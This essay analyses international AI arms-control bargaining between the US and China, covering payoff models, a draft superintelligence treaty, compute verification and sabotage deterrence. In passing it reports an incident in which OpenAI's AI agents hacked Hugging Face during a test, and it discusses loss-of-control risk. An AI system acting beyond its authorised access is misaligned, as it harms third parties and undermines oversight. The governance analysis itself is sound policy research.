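The danger also depends on how the two sides race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence. The first gets *A*, and the other gets *B*, which is normally smaller. Each has an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by the same amount, which represents the harm from disasters such as loss of control or war.

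A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) before subtracting the shared cost. If the gain exceeds the shared cost, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the shared cost is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, though mutual acceleration also remains stable. For example, with *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 0.3, the gain is 12, so a shared cost of 8 would lead to a race and a shared cost of 20 would make restraint possible. When Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose repeatedly, restraint is easier to sustain if a breakthrough is unlikely in any one round, because the other side then has more time to punish cheating.

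The two countries in this model are identical, so neither can be a leader that prefers racing. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions of the risk among the model's limitations. But their version of restraint slows both countries without stopping either, which suggests a way to satisfy a leader. If the leader kept its 85% chance of winning under a mutual slowdown, it would avoid some of the danger and give up little, so it might agree without concessions even at a low *q*. The follower would get more safety and time, but no better chance of winning.

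In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race in which each state decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states have more reason to cut corners on safety when doing so greatly improves their odds. When states do not know their rival's capability, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless there is no risk at all. When each state knows the other's capability, Emery-Xu and colleagues prove only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely indecisive one.

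They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a weapon ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that work on a bomb would succeed, and American spending shifted towards building it quickly. The Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations suggested was improbable. The example fits the model, but wartime fear of Germany could explain the same behaviour.

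The width of the lead also matters. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both sides know where they stand, a leader takes no risks if it is far enough ahead, but gives up nearly all safety if it is barely ahead. A wide lead therefore raises *p* and lowers *q*, which makes a freeze less attractive on both counts. Shared danger is a better argument for restraint in a close race, where the leader would have asked for smaller concessions anyway.

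### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out what a treaty based on shared danger might contain. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft would ban training any AI model using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. This limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can download, took four or five times as many operations as the ban would allow. The draft would also ban research aimed at superintelligence. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored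 facility. The halt could last for decades.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council that ran the treaty, and each could make its own checks on the other. Both could keep using existing AI systems and developing specialised ones, such as self-driving cars, and each would be safer from the other's accidents. China would benefit from ending a race in which it is behind. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, but argue that racing would be worse. The United States might keep one advantage, because it has more chips and could still use them to run existing models.

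A unilateral pause would be a poor substitute for a treaty, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. They also think that even a 10% chance of human extinction should make governments act. In the base case, where *D* is 1, a 10% risk would still leave the leader wanting a concession of 0.065, but it would want none if *D* were above 1.65. Most people would probably consider extinction at least that bad. The greater obstacle is that governments may not believe the risk is as high as 10%. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development.

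### What the two governments believe

The treaty depends on the leading government's own estimate of *q*, not on researchers' estimates. Neither government has announced one, so we have to infer it from what leaders say and do.

American officials worried about losing control of AI before their Chinese counterparts showed much interest. When the two governments held talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical problem and turned the conversation to export controls, according to attendees interviewed by the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, after Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

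*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes how, by September, the U.S. administration had built what amounted to a secret licensing system for the most advanced models. It had kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. A government that does this to one of its own leading companies must see some danger, though it may have been more worried about cyberattacks than about losing control of AI.

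President Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks the risk of disaster is low. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Two months later, Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). In November he described AI as "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said that he and President Xi Jinping wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (2026). These remarks are hard to reconcile with a belief that the race has a one-in-seven chance of ending in disaster.

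Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has given a different reason for continuing. In September he said that the United States could not pause because China would not. A player in a Stag Hunt or a Prisoner's Dilemma might say the same, and a treaty with good inspections could in principle remove that obstacle. But in November he said that the United States "must stay ahead", and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to remain at the frontier. On that view, the danger from a rival's AI is a reason to race. A leader might put the chance of catastrophe at 2% if it wins and 30% if the follower wins. With an 85% chance of winning, it would put the overall risk at about 6% and still want a concession of about 0.17.

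Chinese leaders now talk about losing control of AI much more than their delegates did in 2024. Xi said in a speech in July that AI must always stay under human control, and he raised the subject with Trump when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In September China's spy chief warned that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that this warning matched private thinking inside Xi's government. But Daniel Remler of CNAS told the newspaper that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly from a weaker position. Even if he is wrong, Chinese fear raises the chances of a treaty less than American fear would, because the follower in the base case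 already prefers a freeze.

So far the two governments have agreed mainly to talk. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The plans included sharing testing methods and opening a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither measure slows either country's build-up. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A leader that estimated *q* to be well below the threshold would behave this way, but so would a frightened leader that did not trust China. Some senior American officials doubt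 that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, so we cannot tell from US conduct alone which explanation is right.

### Limits on ordinary military AI

A treaty on drones or targeting software would avert much less of the shared danger than a treaty on superintelligence, because it would not restrict the riskiest research. Suppose the leader lost as much from a treaty as from a complete freeze, but the treaty removed only half of the danger. The leader in the base case would then sign without a concession only if *q* exceeded about 23%, rather than 13.5%. If the treaty removed a tenth of the danger, *q* would have to exceed 55%. The leader would also lose less from a limit on one kind of weapon than from a complete freeze, which brings the threshold back down, but it would then be signing because it had little to lose.

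Ordinary military AI carries some shared danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, and that AI mistakes would repeatedly lead to deaths. But he also said that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how such errors could start or escalate a war, which makes it hard to persuade a leader that avoiding the risk is worth a military sacrifice.

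In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why it was easy to reach.

Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They would limit the main treaty to superintelligence and deal with drones and cyberweapons in separate agreements. This makes the main treaty easier to negotiate but could leave the follower with less. If *q* is 20%, a ban that removed the danger and gave the leader the same share as a freeze would leave the leader 0.12 better off than racing. In a single treaty, the follower could ask for limits on ordinary weapons that used up part of that gain. If the ban came first, the leader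 would already be safe from that danger and would probably want something in return for limiting its drones.

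## The view that no concession could make a treaty worth signing

A promised concession is worth something to the leader only if the follower keeps the treaty, and some American opponents of arms control are sure China would not. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why Beijing might want limits on AI. American law would make American companies obey the limits, while Communist Party members would make sure nobody in China did. China is also behind in the most advanced models and the hardware that runs them, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone else. On this view, a treaty would hold back only the United States, however generous its terms.

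Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to build as fast as it can instead of negotiating, and to deny China the inputs that the United States and its allies control, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them. They cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, makes a broader case that does not depend on AI. He thinks no meaningful limit on arms can serve both the United States, which wants stability, and its rivals, which want to overturn the existing order. Coe and Vaynman point out, however, that if monitoring is good enough, each side will detect cheating at once and respond, so neither has to trust the other or care what it ultimately wants. Whether hostile aims rule out a treaty therefore depends on how good the monitoring and the response could be.

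### Seeing a violation and answering it

Those who would refuse any treaty argue that the leading power could not detect a violation and could not respond to one in time. These two claims need different evidence.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, thinks reliable verification is nearly impossible because states can easily hide or falsify software and training data. He is a technology investor, and a treaty could lower the value of his stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups. Dodge and Hochberg add that the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design in one day without any change an inspector could count. They call meaningful verification against an adversary "almost impossible". According to a note in their article, Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

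These objections are strong against a treaty that restricts what states do with software, but weaker against a limit on computing power, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe judge a technology by how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is integrated into civilian life. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same vessel may hold beer, vaccines or a weapon.

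In Dodge and Hochberg's main historical example, the Treaty of Versailles, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to enforce it. Coe and Vaynman report that the British and French governments both thought Allied supervision in Germany had worked, and that Britain worried about what it would miss as the Allies withdrew that supervision in the 1920s. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the think tank where Dodge works, similarly criticizes Washington for being reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Better sensors would not remove that reluctance.

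Even a determined leader could discover a violation too late. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after the follower has finished the model and copied it, they have "information, not a warning". A violation that went unnoticed for seven months could erase the American lead.

### What the risk of breakout adds to the price

The base case can show how much these worries should matter. Suppose the follower breaks out with probability *x*, and the leader is then left with only 0.3 of the influence in dispute. Otherwise the leader keeps the share *s* that the treaty gives it. Since it expects 0.7075 without a treaty, it signs only if

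(1 − *x*)*s* + 0.3*x* ≥ 0.7075, or *s* ≥ (0.7075 − 0.3*x*) / (1 − *x*).

When *x* is 20%, the leader's minimum share rises from 0.7075 to about 0.81. When *x* is above about 42%, even a promise of all the disputed influence would not satisfy the leader. The last column of the table shows what happens if the leader responds quickly enough to be left with 0.6.

| Chance of breakout | Least the leader accepts if breakout leaves it 0.3 | Least it accepts if breakout leaves it 0.6 |
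|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 20% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 45% | No share is enough | 0.80 |

Dodge and Hochberg in effect put *x* close to 100%. If they are right, the leader should refuse the treaty in either column, and a follower that planned to cheat could offer enormous concessions because it would never have to deliver them. But if *x* is lower, verification can replace concessions. Inspections that cut the chance of breakout from 20% to 5% would reduce the leader's minimum by about 0.08, so the follower should be willing to accept quite intrusive inspections in return for better terms.

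Concessions also affect *x*, which is perhaps the best argument for refusal, though Dodge and Hochberg do not make it. Suppose a follower that breaks out faces the same risk of catastrophe and the same cost of racing as in the base case. Under a plain freeze the follower keeps 0.45, so breaking out is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 58%. Under the smallest concession in the base case, it keeps 0.2925 and the threshold falls to 41%. If the leader demands 0.81 to cover a 20% risk of breakout, the follower keeps 0.19 and the threshold falls to 31%. A leader that asks for more because it expects cheating therefore makes cheating more attractive. Better inspections reduce the risk of breakout without this effect.

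The kind of embargo Dodge and Hochberg want would make a treaty harder to reach. If there were no risk of breakout, raising the leader's chance of victory would shift the bargaining range without narrowing it. But the leader needs extra compensation for that risk, and the follower can concede no more than everything at stake. If the embargo raised the leader's chance of winning from 85% to 95%, a 28% risk of breakout would be enough to rule out any deal.

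### Why states resist inspections

If inspections are so valuable, we would expect states to agree to them more often. Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare because inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. They think the fear of cheating cannot explain the rarity by itself, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side look.

In the main model, one state may secretly arm and the other tries to find out. For a treaty to work, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state does not try it, but must not reveal so much that the second state would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the treaty. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the first state can safely allow, no treaty can work.

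In the model, if inspections showed whether each state was complying and nothing else, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating would only return both sides to where they would have been without a treaty. In the breakout calculation, the leader would then be left with 0.7075 instead of 0.3 and would need no extra concession. The end of an AI treaty might not fully restore the leader's position, because a leader that had closed projects and let its researchers go could not resume at its old pace.

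Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, and a deal to confirm this could have spared both sides the 2003 war. But the office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. So Iraq obstructed the inspectors, and the United States took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons programmes to hide.

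Inspections would probably expose more about an AI leader than about its follower. The chips that inspectors would check may also run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley says that inspectors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory trains its models. The follower could use this knowledge to catch up, while the leader would learn less that was new. Ferguson expects inspections to encourage espionage and the development of offensive cyberweapons. Even a list of sites is sensitive. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) notes that a state that reveals its bases to verify a treaty also reveals possible targets.

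Coe and Vaynman do not claim that leading powers generally have more to lose from inspections, and some of their evidence suggests the opposite. Britain opposed inspections between the wars because they would have shown how weak its defences were. The theory also suggests that closed states should fear inspectors more than open ones, since outsiders already know so much about an open society. China might therefore be the side that refuses. In the 1980s, though, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" of Soviet missile sites and then realised that it could not accept them itself, partly because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology.

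Leaks can cancel the benefit of inspection. If inspections cut the risk of breakout from 20% to 5% but gave away secrets worth about 0.08 to the leader, the leader would demand as large a share as it would without inspections. Daley also describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying restricts access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents at home use the doubts to demand more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Science alone could not settle which number was enough. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

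### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work of enforcing a limit on computing power into watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think existing methods could handle the first two. At a known site, inspectors could measure power use and network traffic, rerun some of the declared work and, as a last resort, have the whole site shut down. New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

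Dodge and Hochberg want to exploit this same concentration for an embargo. They admit that today's controls leak, citing an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Inspectors working with China's consent could see much more than export-control officials do now. Dodge and Hochberg could reply that even a leaky embargo slows China without slowing the United States, while a leaky treaty might slow only the United States.

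Hidden chips are the weak point in verifying a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies could do better. Epoch also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner.

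Satellites alone could not enforce the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so their plan also relies on whistleblowers, intelligence about smuggling networks, and interviews with people such as data-centre operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling. A secret site needs many such people, though a small one needs fewer.

A state with a hidden site could break the treaty long before it could overtake the leader. If each chip did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 10,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about three days. A training run a thousand times larger would take them about eight years, but that time will shrink as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so a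 10-megawatt site could do roughly ten times as much computing after five years, even without better training methods. States might also hide larger sites by generating their own electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much.

Nuclear inspectors have had the same difficulty with hidden sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest systems for verifying nuclear treaties have had no known major failures, although they faced only a few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier system, designed mainly to check declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones. In every known case, the state abandoned its weapons programme or outsiders discovered it before it produced a bomb. Late detection was still useful because building a bomb took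 years, but an AI treaty might not allow as much time.

### Hardware that shrinks the gain from defecting

Aarne and Petrie study flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a processor attached to each AI chip would do part of the checking that inspectors would otherwise do, so a state could reveal less about its own work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a secure enclosure that would protect this processor from tampering.

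Each side would worry that the other had built in a secret way around the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make one processor for each device, which would lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

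Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when states would keep such a treaty. Both sides get 1 if they comply. If one defects, a race follows, with a chance *q* of catastrophe. Winning the race is worth *V*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If the side that defects first has a chance *b* of winning when there is no catastrophe, it has no reason to defect as long as

*V*(1 − *q*)*b* < 1.

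With *V* at 1.5 and *q* at 10%, the treaty is stable if *b* is below about 0.74. Between equals, a defector that the other side caught at once would have only about a 0.5 chance of winning, so the hardware only has to keep the defector's head start small rather than make cheating impossible. The threshold for *b* depends heavily on how much states want to win, and falls to about 0.56 if *V* is 2.

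The leader's decision to sign is harder to explain with this model. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join an equal treaty. But with the same *V* and *q*, racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and the leader would refuse. It would join if *q* were 20%, which would reduce the value of racing to 0.96, or if concessions raised the value of the treaty above 1.08.

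Aarne and Petrie also compare chips that only report violations with chips that block them. If treaties rely on blocking, a state that found a way around it could get ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, and the rival might need time to remove the restrictions. With chips that only report, the rival can respond as soon as it learns of a violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect treaties based on reporting to be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive, which they consider implausible for now.

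By October 2026, researchers had tested some verification methods but had not shown that a complete system would work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) showed that a power meter taking at least two readings a second can reveal training at a site whose operator claims only to run finished models. The method detected training despite most attempts at concealment, and the other attempts made training slower or learning less efficient. But a version meant for long-term monitoring would miss 25 of the concealment set-ups however long inspectors watched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but offers only a schematic design. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes combining checks on the chips, around them and among the staff, but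 lists open problems.

The hardware guarantees in the 2025 reports exist only as designs, and Aarne and Petrie warn that existing commercial security chips would often not be secure enough for a treaty between rivals. Daley wrote in August 2026 that it was still conjecture whether monitors could separate proof of compliance from other secrets when dealing with a hostile state. He recommends that the two countries start testing methods before they negotiate a treaty, as an international group of scientists did for the nuclear test ban. That group's work took two decades, and he thinks there will be less time for AI.

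## The view that the follower has the leverage

A follower that expects the leader to become predominant can try to sabotage the leader's AI projects before that happens, or keep racing in the hope of catching up. A leader that takes either possibility seriously may sign a freeze without receiving any concessions, and might even offer some to get the follower to sign.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

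The best-known argument about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, it could dominate the other states. The other states would therefore have a reason to disable the project before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers.

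A state that wanted to stop a rival's project would start with espionage. Its agents and hackers could then secretly spoil the training data or the model itself, so that the finished system performed badly. Training runs are so unpredictable that the rival might blame bad luck. If this failed, the attacker could openly target cooling systems or nearby power plants, then fire missiles at data centres, and finally threaten things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

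Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary halt to AI development, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. But they think the threat of sabotage could help a state win concessions. A follower able to disable the leader's data centres could demand to inspect them and, in return, spare those that only run consumer services. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Both concessions would be real sacrifices for a leader with more secrets and data centres to protect.

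### What the threat does to the leader's demands

In the base case, racing costs the leader 0.05. If expected sabotage or war raises this to 0.25, the leader's no-treaty value falls from 0.7075 to 0.5075. The freeze is worth 0.55, so the leader no longer needs a concession. It would even give up 0.0425 of its present share to get a treaty. (The 5% chance of a shared catastrophe must now exclude wars that begin with sabotage, or the model would count them twice.)

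The leader accepts the freeze once the threat adds 0.1575 to its expected losses, which equals the concession it would otherwise have demanded. If a war would do the leader as much harm as losing all the influence in dispute, a 16% chance of war would be enough. Sabotage that caused a loss of only 0.10 would not be enough, even if it were certain to happen. But if sabotage slowed the leader enough to cut its chance of winning from 85% to 68%, the leader would accept the freeze even if the sabotage did no other harm.

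A leader that would accept a freeze may still be able to get a better deal. The table shows how different kinds of sabotage would change the bargaining range.

| Effect of the sabotage | Least the leader accepts | Most the follower would let it have | Leader's share if they split the gain equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Leader's cost of racing rises to 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
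| Leader's chance of winning falls to 60% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Hurting the leader makes it willing to settle for less but doesn't improve the follower's prospects without a treaty, so the follower would still concede almost everything if pressed. The follower does better with sabotage that also gives it a real chance of winning. An equal split would leave the leader with less than its present 0.55 only in the last row.

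The threat also has to be believable. Suppose an attack has an even chance of restoring the present balance, which is worth 0.45 to the follower, and otherwise leaves the follower with nothing. The attack is then worth 0.225 minus any other losses it brings the follower. Racing is worth only 0.0425 to the follower, so it would attack if those losses were below about 0.18. Covert sabotage might meet that condition, but a war against a nuclear power would not. A follower that already had a treaty would be much harder to provoke. The smallest concession that satisfies the leader in the base case leaves the follower with 0.2925, which is more than the 0.225 it could expect from an attack with no other losses. The follower's threat is most believable when the leader refuses to negotiate at all.

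### Objections to MAIM

Nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI systems improve gradually, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the hard problems. Satellites would be little help in tracking this progress, and Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, expects tracking to get harder as companies keep their best models to themselves for longer. A reader commenting on the essay predicts that rival governments will mostly see a harmless commercial product whose military uses grow slowly and out of sight. If so, there may never be a clear moment to strike, and the leader can keep advancing in small steps.

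The case for sabotage is strongest when the follower expects the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the follower's survival is then at stake. A leader heading only for conventional predominance could have less to fear from sabotage, and so more reason to hold out for concessions.

The leader could also protect its projects, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this is impractical because data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), describes other options. A state could conceal its projects, intercept attacks, or spread its facilities among allies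 and prepare to rebuild them. He warns that the state would have to pay for most of this in advance, and that an attacker could still target whatever was left unprotected.

*AGI Rideout*, a strategy that Frelinger and Mueller set out for RAND in 2026, aims for this kind of resilience. They want the United States to be able to withstand attacks on its AI industry and counter a rival's new AI-enabled forces without restricting its own progress. If that worked, the expected harm from sabotage would fall and the leader would again ask for concessions, though slightly smaller ones than before, because it would have to pay for this protection if it raced.

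Escalation is a danger for both sides. A follower that attacked data centres could expect attacks on its own, and neither government could be sure where the exchange would stop. Mueller notes that a state can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, but that this works poorly if it cannot tell who attacked. The follower would therefore be safest using covert methods, which may also be the easiest for the leader to recover from. The leader might instead try to destroy the follower's means of attack first, at the risk of starting a major war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, objects to great powers enforcing controls on AI by threatening to attack each other, and proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

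### How likely preventive war is

Analysts disagree widely about how likely fear of an AI lead is to cause a war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues, a group of RAND researchers, at the low extreme. The RAND group's 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists six ways AI could cause the next big war, "and why it probably won't".

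Delaney is nearer the high end. He thinks a country that alone had superintelligence would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that no other state could then hold it to its earlier promises. Rivals might accept its success if they could be sure of sharing the benefits, but since they cannot, some may prefer to fight early. One reader replied that after looking into the question, he put the chance of such an advantage below 10%, and that he expects governments to be sceptical too and so to see a rival's superintelligence as nowhere near a reason for war.

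Fearon doubts that an AI lead could undo nuclear deterrence and concludes, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, that governments have no good reason to launch pre-emptive attacks. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack just as readily as one that was right.

But Mueller also gives reasons why China might not want to attack even if it expected the United States to develop advanced AI first. Chinese leaders might plan to steal the results and put them to better use, which would make destroying the laboratories counterproductive. They might also doubt that the US government could control and exploit a system owned by a private company.

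Few historical cases closely resemble a follower attacking the leading AI power. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In each case, the state that attacked or considered attacking was stronger than its target and already had nuclear weapons. A follower that attacked the leader would be taking a much greater risk.

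Even a small chance of war could matter to the leader, though. If the leader put the chance at 2%, it would drop its demand for a concession only if the war would do about eight times as much harm as all the influence in dispute is worth. A nuclear war might well be that bad, but an exchange of cyberattacks would not be. How far the two governments expect a conflict to escalate may therefore matter more than how likely they think one is to start.

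A leader that fears war has its own reasons to reassure the follower. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance would not be an undue concession, because its purpose is to spare the United States a very costly war. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than the ability to win. One of Mueller's three strategies for preventing attacks is to "reassure and reward", which could include sharing technology.

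### Technology in return for staying out of the race

A follower that might win the race has leverage even if it never threatens an attack. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares technology to persuade such a follower to drop out. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully.

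In the model, two states compete over many rounds to reach a breakthrough that would give the winner a large and lasting advantage. In every round, each state decides whether to pay for research. Research can lead to useful discoveries on the way to the breakthrough, but it can also cause accidents that harm both sides. The leader can then share some of what it knows. Under the bargain, the follower stops pursuing the breakthrough while the leader carries on and shares other discoveries. If either side breaks its promise, both go back to racing.

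Both sides can gain from this. The follower gets technology without paying to develop it, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing. Accidents should also be less common, because only the leader experiments and the follower receives technology the leader has already tested.

Cash payments from the leader to the follower can fail because the gap between the two sides keeps growing. Suppose the follower is one discovery behind, the leader makes one discovery a year, and the follower can mount a serious challenge only while it is fewer than four behind. After three years the follower can no longer catch up, so the leader can stop paying without fear of punishment. The follower foresees this and plans to start racing again in the third year, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so it has no reason to pay in the second year or, by the same reasoning, in the first.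 A single large payment at the start would also fail, because the follower could take the money and keep racing.

If the leader instead shares one discovery for each new one it makes, the follower stays one step behind. The follower can then threaten to resume the race as effectively in the tenth year as in the first, so the leader continues to have a reason to keep its promise. Cash can still work in some conditions, for example if discoveries come so slowly that the leader would have to keep paying for a very long time.

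Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of coming first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simpler calculation than theirs shows why. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and a race costs each side 10. Under the bargain the leader is certain to win, but it shares technology that is worth 15 to the follower and costs the leader 15 in lost advantage. If *f* is the follower's chance of winning a race, the follower accepts the bargain when

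15 ≥ 100*f* − 10, so *f* can be at most 25%.

The leader accepts it when

100 − 15 ≥ 100(1 − *f*) − 10, so *f* must be at least 5%.

A follower close behind, with a 40% chance of winning, would rather race than take the bargain. One far behind, with only a 2% chance, would gladly take it, but the leader would not offer it. The leader could share less with a distant follower, but the gap would then grow and the bargain would have the same problem as cash.

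The follower's 15% chance of winning in the base case is inside these limits. If an embargo raised the leader's chance to 95%, the leader would have almost no reason to share anything. The limits depend on invented numbers, but Yotov and colleagues (2025) also find that a leader can have an incentive to block transfers of dual-use technology. In their economic model, two countries divide their resources between production and arms, and the incentive arises when the gap between them is large, their output is poorly protected from conflict, and the follower has limited ability to absorb advanced technology.

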